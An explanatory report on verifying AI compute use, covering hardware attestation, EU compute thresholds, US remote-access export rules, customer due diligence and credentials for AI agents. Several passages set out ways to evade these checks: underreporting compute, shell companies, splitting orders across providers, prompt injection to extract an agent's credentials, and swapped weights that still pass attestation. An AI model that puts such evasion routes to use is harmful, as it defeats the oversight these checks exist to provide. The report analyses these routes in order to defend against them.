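# Verifying who requests AI compute, where models come from and what is running

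## What attestation is and why AI compute rules need it

Attestation means making a signed statement about something's state or origin that someone else can check. In computing, the statement is usually about a machine. For example, a laptop attests to its operating system version before it can join an office network, and a phone attests to its fingerprint reader before a website accepts a login. AI policy researchers want to use attestation for compute governance, which means steering AI development through rules on the chips, data centres and cloud services it needs. Those rules often apply to machines that the rule-maker cannot access, held by firms with reasons not to be fully open.

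Suppose a company in one country asks a data centre in another for 4,000 AI chips for sixty days. Its application gives a company name and says the company will continue training a language model whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) it licensed from another developer. The company promises that the result will be a customer-service assistant. Paperwork cannot establish who is asking, where the model and the chips came from, or what will run. The name may belong to a shell company whose real owner could not lawfully buy the chips. The weights may be stolen, and smugglers may have brought the chips. Once the machines are on, the customer may run a different program from the one it described. A regulator abroad may have no more reason to trust the data centre's word than the customer's.

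### Compute as a lever

The case for regulating AI through its hardware is that compute can be controlled in ways that data, algorithms and trained models can't. Those are files, and once someone publishes or steals a file, nobody can recall the copies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. It is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large building with its own cooling and a power supply that can exceed 100 megawatts. It is excludable because users must either have the chips or rent them from someone who does and who can cut off access. It is quantifiable because anyone with access to the chips can count them and look up their speed. The supply chain is also very narrow. TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced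 AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML builds.

An operator can put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant. Even a satellite photograph of the right site does not show which models are inside, as Sastry and colleagues admit. Identifying them requires separating the AI work from the other jobs that most data centres run, which takes the owner's cooperation and raises privacy problems. "Quantifiable" also covers two quantities. Counting the chips in a cluster gives its capacity, the most it could compute, but a rule about models needs the amount of compute that a particular model used, which can't be determined from a chip count.

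The European Union's rule is of the second sort. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in total, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The model is then classed as having "systemic risk", and its provider takes on further duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will, and to include the information that demonstrates this. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*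 (2026).

But the provider supplies the number. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States (under an executive order revoked in January 2025) and the United Kingdom (under a voluntary scheme) all relied on self-reported figures. None of the three had built an independent technical way to check them.

How much room this leaves becomes clear from the arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) leave the method of estimation to the provider and describe two:

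- from the hardware, C = N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip and U the share of that speed actually achieved;
- from the model, C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D the number of tokens (fragments of text) in training. This version suits large language models of the ordinary dense kind.

Suppose each of the 4,000 chips has a peak of 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40% of it. Over sixty days, they perform about 8.3 × 10^24 operations. If the model has 100 billion parameters and reads 14 trillion tokens, the second formula gives 8.4 × 10^24. The estimates agree, and both are under the threshold. But the compute used to produce the weights a developer starts from also counts. If the licensed model had already taken 3 × 10^24 operations, the true total is about 1.13 × 10^25 and the extra duties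 apply. A company could avoid those duties by leaving out the licence and saying it trained the model from scratch, and both estimates would still be correct for the run they describe. The guidelines also accept an error of 30%, so a provider could report 0.9 × 10^25 in good faith when the real figure is 1.17 × 10^25.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, surveys ways a regulator could check a reported figure, without proposing a particular regime. One is to compare estimates of this kind, perhaps with a third based on electricity use, and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. The study concedes that this comparison cannot detect fraudulent reporting, because the provider supplies the inputs, and that honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. Cloud companies' billing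 and monitoring records would be better evidence, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, a customer can split its work between several clouds, and the firm that owns the cloud is sometimes the firm that trains the model. The study concludes that checking without an intermediary would require the authority or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. Attestation is an attempt to get evidence from the hardware without an inspector having to visit it.

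The threshold may not deserve this effort. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, since models now also gain ability from computation at the time of use and from data that other models generate. They argue only that regulators can still use compute to pick out the ten or twenty most advanced models for scrutiny, provided they keep moving the threshold. The Commission has the power to move it, but the figure was still 10^25 in the Act's text as of 27 July 2026. This limited defence seems right, and a regulator who switched to some other quantity would still have to verify it.

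### Cryptographic terms

A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. Changing one weight in a 200-gigabyte model changes the whole string, and for a sound hash function, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A 64-character hash can therefore identify the entire model. A *measurement* is a hash that a machine records of its code, settings or data so that any change can be detected.

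A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes the signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If the company signs its application and a broker then changes 4,000 chips to 8,000, the check fails. The person checking also needs to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder, and a *certificate chain* links several certificates. For example, a chip maker uses its master key to sign the key for a product line, then uses that key to sign the key inside an individual chip. Anyone with the maker's master public key can use the chain to verify the key in a chip they have never seen.

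A *nonce* is a random number generated for a single use. If a bank sends a new one with every login and requires a signed reply containing it, an attacker cannot log in by replaying a recording of yesterday's reply.

A *commitment* fixes a piece of data now without revealing it. The company could hash its list of training data together with a long random string and give the regulator only the hash. If an inspector asks for the list a year later, the company hands over the list and the string, and the inspector recomputes the hash to check that it matches. The random string stops people from guessing the list and testing their guess against the hash. A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The company could use one to show that the compute total in its commitment is below 10^25 while keeping the total secret.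 The proof doesn't show that the committed total matches what any machine did, so it would pass even if the company had made the total up.

### The roles in remote attestation

In remote attestation, a machine proves to a distant party what hardware it has and what software it is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the common vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, published it in January 2023 as RFC 9334. This informational document defines roles and messages but leaves formats and protocols to others.

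| Role | What it produces | In the opening request |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Evidence: claims about its own state, normally signed | A server with some of the 4,000 chips |
| Endorser | Endorsement: an assurance that the device measures and signs reliably | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Reference values: the measurements to expect if the claim is true | The publisher of the agreed training software |
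| Verifier | Attestation result: a signed appraisal of the evidence | A laboratory that the other parties accept |
| Relying party | A decision | The developer who licensed the weights and holds the key that decrypts them |

The relying party could also be a regulator. Evidence differs between vendors' devices and few regulators could interpret it, so it is useful to have a separate verifier. The relying party then needs a trust relationship only with the verifier, instead of with every manufacturer. Evidence can reach the verifier in two ways. In the "passport" model, the attester sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a result back and shows that result to whoever wants it. In the "background-check" model, the attester gives the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it unread to the verifier.

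The attester measures its software in layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the core of the operating system, and that core can measure an application. No layer measures itself, so a tampered operating system cannot supply a clean measurement of itself. Nothing measures the first layer, called the root of trust, so confidence in it can come only from the manufacturer's endorsement.

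A positive result does not oblige the relying party to do anything. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trust, a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, a quality of that system that can inform the choice. Evidence bears on trustworthiness, so "proof of trust" is a slightly odd phrase. It is sometimes used as a loose label for answers to all three questions together, but it has no settled technical meaning in AI governance, and unrelated blockchain schemes use similar words. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists verifying training data, chip location and compute workloads as separate unsolved problems, and its list contains no protocol that joins them.

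### One challenge and response

Take the background-check route, with the licensing developer as relying party. The company's server has the encrypted weights and wants the key.

1. The developer asks the verifier for a nonce. The verifier generates one, notes the time and sends it to the developer, who passes it to the server.
2. A protected component in the server gathers the measurements of the firmware, the operating system and the training program, adds the nonce, and signs everything with the chip's private key. This is the evidence.
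3. The server sends the evidence to the developer, who forwards it to the verifier.
4. The verifier follows the certificate chain from the chip's key up to the maker's key, which it already holds, and confirms that nobody has revoked a certificate along the way. It checks the signature, compares the nonce with the one it sent, and makes sure that no more than, say, thirty seconds have passed.
5. The verifier compares each measurement with its reference value. A training program with one altered line has a different hash and fails here.
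6. The verifier signs a result, valid for perhaps ten minutes, and sends it to the developer.
7. The developer checks the verifier's signature and the expiry time, applies a policy of its own (the licence might list particular chips, for instance), and releases the key or refuses.

The nonce shows that the server signed after step 1, but not when it took the measurements. A server that measured its software at startup three weeks ago will sign those same values with today's nonce. Birkholz and colleagues add that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces the evidence. A tighter time limit leaves less time for such a change but cannot rule it out.

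Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, ran a small version of this exchange on an emulated security chip. The signed data included the nonce and the hash of an AI agent's recorded output. The verifier accepted the expected state with a fresh nonce. When Sokolov changed the digest that stood for the model, the signature was still valid, but the verifier flagged that the measurement no longer matched. It also rejected an old reply checked against a new nonce, and a forged output presented with a genuine reply. This is decent evidence that the logic works, but because the chip was emulated and the digest was a stand-in, the test doesn't show how real hardware would fare against an attacker.

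### Identity, integrity and behaviour

A server can pass all seven steps and still belong to the wrong people. Integrity means that a machine's state matches the reference values, while identity concerns which machine it is or who owns it. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a firm that wants only the laptops it owns on its network, not every healthy laptop of the same make. Conversely, a customer whose identity is well documented can load an altered program, so neither an identity check nor an integrity check can replace the other.

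Integrity also does not guarantee good behaviour. A match shows only that the program is the expected one. If that program is a general training script, it can produce a customer-service assistant or a model for writing malware, depending on the training data, and the script's measurement is the same in both cases. Birkholz and colleagues write of systems in a good state "for some value of 'good'", and a person has to decide what counts as good when drawing up the reference list. Even a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it, will run a harmful program if that program is on the list.

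A valid signature does not prove that the signed statement is true. Providers submit their notifications under the AI Act through an online platform that, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, ensures the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of the documents. An authentic filing can still leave out the licensed weights. Sokolov makes the same point about signed logs from AI agents: the signature shows that the record came from a key held by the operator's software, but the operator may have swapped that software. Evidence from hardware is better because the operator does not write it. But a thief who extracts a chip's private key, or a factory worker who gets the wrong key endorsed, can produce evidence that passes every step. According to Sokolov, hardware attestation still requires trust, but in the chip vendor and the verifier.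 That may be an improvement for a regulator who already relies on the vendor, but a government that suspects the vendor of working for a rival state gains much less.

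## Who is asking: verifying the customer

None of the seven steps between the server and the verifier shows who is renting the server. To find out, a provider has to establish four facts about the customer, and a request can pass on one and fail on another. The *legal identity* is the person or registered organisation that signs the contract, which a passport or a company register extract can prove. The *beneficial owners* are the people who ultimately own or control that organisation, directly or through other companies. The *end user* is whoever uses the compute, and the *end use* is what they do with it.

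Suppose the company that wants 4,000 chips has its registered office in Singapore, and the data centre is in Malaysia. An exporter can confirm the company's name, address and directors in the register. If a manufacturer in Shenzhen owns all the shares, those details are still genuine, but exporting advanced chips to the company requires a US licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, confirmed this on 31 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the requirement applies anywhere in the world to subsidiaries of companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. As a legal analysis on Mondaq points out, an exporter therefore has to identify the customer's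 parent company before shipping.

The Singapore company might instead be a reseller with no foreign parent that rents the chips out again by the hour. It would pass checks on its identity and ownership, but the data centre would not know who the end user was. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, addresses this by requiring whoever receives the chips to run "rigorous" checks on its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The original supplier then depends on checks that it does not carry out.

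Shell companies are harder to verify because their documents may mislead. A shell has no business of its own and can exist only to hold an account, with hired directors who know little about the owner. Before September 2025, a subsidiary of a firm on a US restricted list escaped the restrictions unless BIS had listed it separately. Listed firms could keep creating affiliates, which BIS then had to add one by one (Gibson Dunn, *A Watershed Moment for Export Controls*, 2025). BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to any company that listed parties own by 50% or more, directly or indirectly, alone or together (JD Supra, *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications*, 2025). If one listed firm holds 30% of the Singapore company and another holds 25%, the rule covers that company. BIS suspended the rule on 10 November 2025, and the suspension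 lasts until 9 November 2026 unless BIS extends it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The ownership threshold also misses companies controlled in other ways, such as by a 40% shareholder who appoints most of the board.

Even a complete and accurate ownership chart doesn't show how a customer will use the compute. A company whose owners raise no concerns can still say it will train an assistant and then train something else.

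### Customer checks by compute providers

Banks have dealt with these problems for decades through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. They verify a new customer's identity, look for the people behind a company, examine risky customers more closely, and report suspicious activity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government have compute providers run similar checks. The government would set a compute threshold high enough to exempt most developers, and would adjust it as AI changed. Providers would verify the customers above it, keep records, and report any that are high-risk.

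Egan and Heim argue that rented compute is easier to control than sold chips. An exporter cannot recall a chip after shipping it, but a cloud provider can limit how much a customer uses and cut off access at any time. Much of the proposal's value depends on what the provider can see, because it has to notice a problem before it can respond.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers largely already have enough non-confidential information to estimate how much compute a job has used, and whether it is large-scale training or inference (running a finished model). A provider has to know how many chips a customer has reserved, and for how long, to send a bill. It can also measure power draw and network traffic without reading the data being sent. A large training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, with heavy data traffic between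 them, while traffic to a public service rises and falls with its users' activity. Reinforcement learning is harder to distinguish from inference, because the model spends much of its training time generating answers, as it would when serving users.

The billing records are in chip-hours, which the provider has to convert into operations. The company's 4,000 chips over sixty days come to 5.76 million chip-hours. A chip with a peak of 10^15 operations a second can perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 in an hour, so the order can't exceed 2.07 × 10^25 operations. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, the real figure is 8.3 × 10^24. The provider therefore can't tell from the bill alone whether the run crosses 10^25. A cautious rule would start the checks at 2.8 million chip-hours, the earliest point at which a customer could have crossed 10^25, and the company would reach it on day 29. This rule would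 flag some customers who are well under the limit, but they would only get a closer look. Heim and colleagues' method also can't reveal the compute already used for the licensed weights, since that is on another provider's bill.

### The rule proposed in January 2024

The US government came close to requiring such checks. An executive order in January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers, mainly because hackers were renting American servers. A second order, in October 2023, added a requirement that providers report foreign customers who trained large AI models. On 29 January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule to carry out both orders.

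Each provider would have had to run a customer identification programme and make its foreign resellers run one too. The programme would have collected each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have identified any beneficial owner, defined in the proposal as an individual who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at least 25% of it. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers' training runs for models that could help with serious cyberattacks. The 2023 order set the threshold at 10^26 operations on a very large cluster, which would apply until Commerce set other conditions. The company's 4,000 chips would need about two years to reach that threshold, so the provider would have had to identify the company but not report its run.

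Comments closed on 29 April 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when the new administration revoked the 2023 order, which was the basis for the reports on AI training. The administration left the 2021 order in place.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Export controls did not fill the gap, because BIS did not regard renting out a computer as exporting it. BIS took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could rent the same chip in a third country. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give BIS authority over remote access, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’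 Remote Access* (2026) reported.

BIS then filed an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 without waiting for that authority, and the rule took effect on 19 November. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that Commerce relied on a 2018 statute to skip the usual prior comment period. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

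The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access to advanced AI chips by controlling where the chips go. A company needs a licence to export or re-export such a chip, or to transfer it within a foreign country, if it knows that the chip is going to a data centre that will provide "a significant volume of computing power", directly or indirectly, to an entity headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or to one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS decides applications case by case. The rule applies to these data centres "wherever located", and its main targets are in third countries, although Johnson describes the covered data centres as being in the embargoed countries. Renting computing power is still not in itself an export. The Wiley alert therefore describes the old position as materially narrowed, though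 not entirely overturned.

**Significant compute.** The threshold is 12 million units of aggregate "total processing performance" (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chips in the running example reach their 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, each has a TPP of 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. At that rating, 750 chips would reach the threshold, and an order for 4,000 would total 64 million, more than five times the threshold.

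This limits capacity, regardless of how long the customer keeps the chips. A Chinese-owned customer with 5,000 chips for one afternoon exceeds the limit, while one with 750 chips stays under it even though, at 40% utilisation, it could perform 10^25 operations in about thirteen months. The rule suits its purpose of denying large clusters to particular companies, but it cannot measure the compute that went into a model.

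The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The wording is less clear about whose use counts, because BIS refers to supplying "an entity" in one passage and "companies" in another. A hundred Chinese start-ups using eight chips each are far below the threshold if it applies to each customer, but if their use is added together, it comes to 800 chips and the data centre needs a licence.

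**Headquarters and ultimate parent.** BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The rule's summary and background set no ownership percentage and give no test for where a company is headquartered. Suppose a Beijing investor holds 30% of the Singapore company and the founders hold the rest. An individual with that stake would have been a beneficial owner under the 2024 proposal, while a listed firm with the same stake would not have triggered the Affiliates Rule. Under the November rule, the provider has to look into the stake, but a 30% shareholder is not obviously a parent. A harder case is a company that moves its head office and senior staff from Shanghai to Singapore but leaves its engineers where they were. Its papers will show a Singaporean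 headquarters, and the provider has to judge whether to believe them.

That judgement matters because liability depends on "knowledge", which in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to look, so a provider that asks no questions risks liability. A provider may avoid liability if it asks reasonable questions and the customer lies convincingly. The standard therefore encourages checks but does not ensure that customers' answers are true.

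**Identification, records and reports.** In that summary, BIS doesn't list what companies must collect, whereas the 2024 proposal listed names, payment details and internet addresses. Companies have to work out for themselves what robust diligence means. The general export regulations already require them to keep records of covered transactions for five years. The only regular report BIS highlights is tied to the new licences for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if monthly reports are filed. Morrison Foerster say the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must file these reports.

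The check also has to continue after delivery. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later gives a Chinese-owned company access above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to get a licence or face future export restrictions. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments "contestable", so operators may not agree that their past business was unlawful.

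One exemption depends on end use. BIS leaves out "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use, because it considers them less dangerous. A Chinese-owned video company could therefore rent 2,000 chips in Malaysia to rank videos, but the data centre would need a licence if the company used the chips to train a language model. Ownership documents do not show how the chips are used, so the data centre would have to rely on the company's word, traffic patterns or evidence from the machines.

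### Data centres inside the United States

The November rule covers chips that leave the United States or move between parties abroad. A data centre in Virginia that rents its chips to a foreign customer over the internet exports nothing, so the rule appears not to cover it. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced on 26 June 2026, addresses this case. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, 2026) explains that the bill is needed because a Chinese customer does not have to own a restricted chip if an American cloud provider will rent one out.

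The sponsors' descriptions of the bill do not quite match. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, which existing law discourages by restricting the disclosure of customers' content and records to the government. But Moolenaar said it would "require" providers to protect their products by verifying their users' identity, in a statement that also appears in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole*. The difference matters because permission to report helps providers that already suspect a customer but does not make other providers check who their customers are.

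The Remote Access Security Act would go further by letting BIS license remote access directly and penalise violations, wherever the chip is. Its reach would depend on its definitions. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports closing the gap but argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly.

### Identity checks for restricted models

AI companies face the same four questions when they decide who may use a model. Ownership entered their terms before the November rule, when Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in places such as China. A joint venture exactly half owned by a Chinese company would pass Anthropic's test, but would fail the Affiliates Rule's test of "50 percent or more" if that company were on a US export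 restriction list.

OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a person's government-issued identity document before using some of its models through its developer interface. One document can verify only one organisation every 90 days, which makes it slower to open many accounts. The check ties a real person to the account, but a shell company can also find someone to present a document.

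Anthropic took a more restrictive approach with Project Glasswing. In April 2026 it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing the model's hacking ability, and gave selected organisations access to secure their software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviews the public evidence on that ability. Choosing a few known organisations in advance avoids most of the problem of shell companies, because a newly formed company has no reputation that would get it selected. It does not show which employee is using the model, or whether that employee is looking for flaws in the organisation's own software or in someone else's. It is also hard to extend to thousands of customers, including small security firms with good reasons to want the model.

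A model company can examine a customer's requests as well as the account, which gives it an advantage over a compute provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that three Chinese developers drew more than 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had passed whatever checks applied when they were opened, and Anthropic connected them by their pattern of requests. A provider of bare chips, which does not read its customers' data, would have far less evidence to work with.

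### Splitting, relocation, privacy and cost

Dividing an order between providers is the simplest way around a threshold. The company could rent 667 chips from each of six unrelated data centres, each supplying about 10.7 million units of TPP, comfortably under the limit. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on eight separate groups of machines and matched ordinary training with 500 times less communication, which weakens the traditional objection that training needs all the chips in one place with very fast connections. If the six sites exchanged updates in this way, they might count as linked, but the rule depends on what the operator knows, and no operator would know about the other five.

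A better reply is to add up each customer's use across providers. That requires a register to which every provider reports, and a way to recognise the same beneficial owner behind six company names. The November rule's combination of linked sites and due diligence falls short of this, so the objection still applies to the rule. Splitting is still risky for the customer, because each extra shell company and contract gives someone another chance to notice.

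Relocation threatens this rule less than it would a purely domestic one. The end-use control applies to covered chips worldwide, so moving a job from Malaysia to another country does not avoid it. Building a US-origin chip into a foreign-made server does not avoid it either, because Morrison Foerster report that the usual exemption for small amounts of American content is unavailable. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Customers could still avoid the rule by using chips outside US jurisdiction, or escape enforcement in a country where American officials cannot investigate and local authorities will not. The first problem becomes more serious as other suppliers improve, and only agreement between governments would address the second.

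The privacy objection concerns the customer's data and weights, and its ownership records. Heim and colleagues have a fair answer for data and weights, since chip-hours and traffic volumes reveal little about them, though they do reveal some things a competitor would pay for, such as when a developer began a large run. Collecting ownership records is harder to defend. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that the EU's data protection law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may prohibit companies from obtaining the ownership data that BIS requires under the Affiliates Rule. A provider facing this conflict can protect itself by turning the customer away, but this penalises customers who have done nothing wrong. Cryptographic credentials could let a customer prove where its parent company is without handing over a full list of shareholders, provided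 that a trusted issuer had checked the list.

The cost to small customers depends on how much compute a customer must use before checks apply. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 750 chips cost $36,000 a day, and a company paying that can afford to produce its ownership papers. The 2024 proposal set no such minimum for identification, so it would have applied to a foreign student renting one server. The November rule may also reach small customers if BIS counts all Chinese-owned use of a data centre together, because the operator would then need to know the parent of every company, even one with only eight chips. Parker Poe found no commercial screening tool that could add up ownership stakes across the different US restricted lists, so staff must do some of this work by hand. Large cloud companies can spread that expense over many customers, but a small provider may find it cheaper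 to refuse anyone whose ownership takes more than an hour to trace.

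## Credentials for software agents and private users

Suppose the Singapore company passes every ownership check and the data centre opens an account for it. The company could then leave all ordering to an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses the next step and other software carries it out, for example by sending a request to the data centre's booking system. The data centre would know whose account to charge, but not which program sent the request, whether the company allowed that program to spend money, or whether an intruder now controls it.

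Many companies add to the problem by letting agents share credentials. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey by the software firm Gravitee in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request. *Back to the Future*, a post from the US government's standards institute, NIST, points out that a key doesn't prove identity, because anyone with a copy can use it, and companies often leave copies in configuration files and logs. If five agents share a key and one books 4,000 chips overnight, the data centre's records show only the key. Cancelling the key would stop the other four agents as well.

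### Authentication, authorisation and delegation

*Authentication* establishes which agent sent a request. *Authorisation* determines what that agent may do. In *delegation*, a person or organisation, called the principal, gives an agent part of its own authority. A booking system could authenticate an agent and still have to refuse its order because the company that is its principal only allowed it to look up prices. In another case, an employee might give an agent permission to order without having any authority over the budget.

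Most online services handle permissions with OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets someone give, for example, a calendar app access to their email account without sharing their password. The user approves the app, and a server issues it an access token with limited rights. Sharif (2026) argues in *Agent Identity Framework* that OAuth identifies the registered application but not which agent inside it makes the decisions. Two agents in one application look the same in the records, and withdrawing the application's access stops both.

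In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) think existing standards can cover most of this. They treat each agent as a *workload*, a running program with its own name and credentials. The access token names the agent in one field and the principal it acts for in another, so the data centre can record that the booking agent placed an order for the company. If the agent logged in with an employee's password instead, the records would show the employee placing the order.

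### Short-lived certificates

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is the most mature system for naming workloads. Its reference software, SPIRE, gives the booking agent an identity as follows.

1. An administrator registers the agent on a central server. According to SPIFFE's *Registering workloads*, the entry contains a name, one or more conditions that the program must meet, and a parent, which is normally the machine where it may run.
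2. The server sends the entry to a small helper program on that machine.
3. When the booking agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity. The helper inspects the running process and compares what it finds with the conditions. These could include the user account the process runs under and the hash of its container image, the package that holds its software. A different program on the same machine would fail.
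4. If everything matches, the agent receives a private key and a certificate signed with the server's own key, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains.
5. The agent and the booking system exchange certificates, and each proves that it holds the matching private key.

The certificate lasts one hour by default, according to CNCF's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, and the software replaces it automatically. Kasselman and colleagues regard short lifetimes as an alternative to revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires. A thief who copies the key halfway through the hour can use it for only thirty minutes, but that is long enough to book 4,000 chips for a month. So the data centre also has to check the agent's authority while the job runs. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services subscribe to security alerts and stop relying on stored approvals as soon as an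 alert withdraws them.

SPIFFE can also issue tokens but advises using certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it. Kasselman and colleagues add that the language model must never have access to the credentials. Otherwise an attacker could extract them through prompt injection, by planting text in a web page or document that the model treats as an instruction. Keeping the key in separate software prevents this leak, but a hijacked model could still send that software an order to sign.

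### Passing on part of a budget

Suppose the company authorises its booking agent to spend 100,000 chip-hours, worth $200,000 at the $2 price assumed earlier. The booking agent passes 20,000 of them to a second agent that tests the model.

| Limit | Company to booking agent | Booking agent to testing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Chips at one time | 4,000 | 512 |
| Last day | 31 March | 15 March |
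| Permitted work | Training and testing | Testing |
| Further delegation | Allowed once | Forbidden |

Each limit in the second grant is tighter than in the first. Under a rule that Otsuka and colleagues call *scope attenuation*, a delegation may narrow the permissions it passes on but never widen them. When the testing agent asks for 500 chips for ten hours, the data centre checks the agent's certificate, the booking agent's signature on the second grant and the company's signature on the first. It also checks that the second grant fits within the first and that the request fits within both. It then deducts 5,000 chip-hours from each grant, leaving 15,000 in the second and 95,000 in the first.

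Inside the data centre, the order may pass through separate programs for scheduling, storage and billing. Kasselman and colleagues suggest first exchanging the access token for a *transaction token*, which applies to one order with fixed details, so someone who finds it in a log can't use it to increase the order from 5,000 chip-hours to 50,000.

Narrowing permissions does not by itself keep total use within a budget. The booking agent, which has 100,000 chip-hours, could grant 60,000 to each of two agents. Each grant would be narrower than its own, but together they would total 120,000. Chip-hours are used up, unlike permission to read a file, so someone has to keep a running balance. If the grants are valid at two data centres, the company must divide the budget between them in advance or the data centres must share the balance. The same balance is needed to catch copies, since Otsuka and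 colleagues note that hundreds of instances of an agent can present a single credential.

The chain of signatures is also harder to verify than the example suggests. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace an action back to the person who first authorised it. Services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. A data centre can check that 20,000 is less than 100,000, but it may not know whether "evaluation" in one company's grant counts as "testing" in another's. If the testing agent belongs to a contractor, the data centre may have no reason to trust the server that issued the agent's certificate.

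The data centre could ask an employee to confirm each order, but NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Asking only about orders above, say, 10,000 chip-hours would keep the requests rare, though an agent could avoid confirmation by placing smaller orders.

### Valid credentials on compromised agents

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out in *Who Governs the Machine?* that an agent can have a valid SPIFFE certificate while running a compromised model. For example, an intruder could replace the weights that the testing agent loads from a storage server when it starts. The container image wouldn't change, so if the registered conditions cover only the image and the user account, SPIRE would give the altered agent a new certificate every hour. Otsuka and colleagues describe the general weakness as authenticating the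 container of an identity but not its content.

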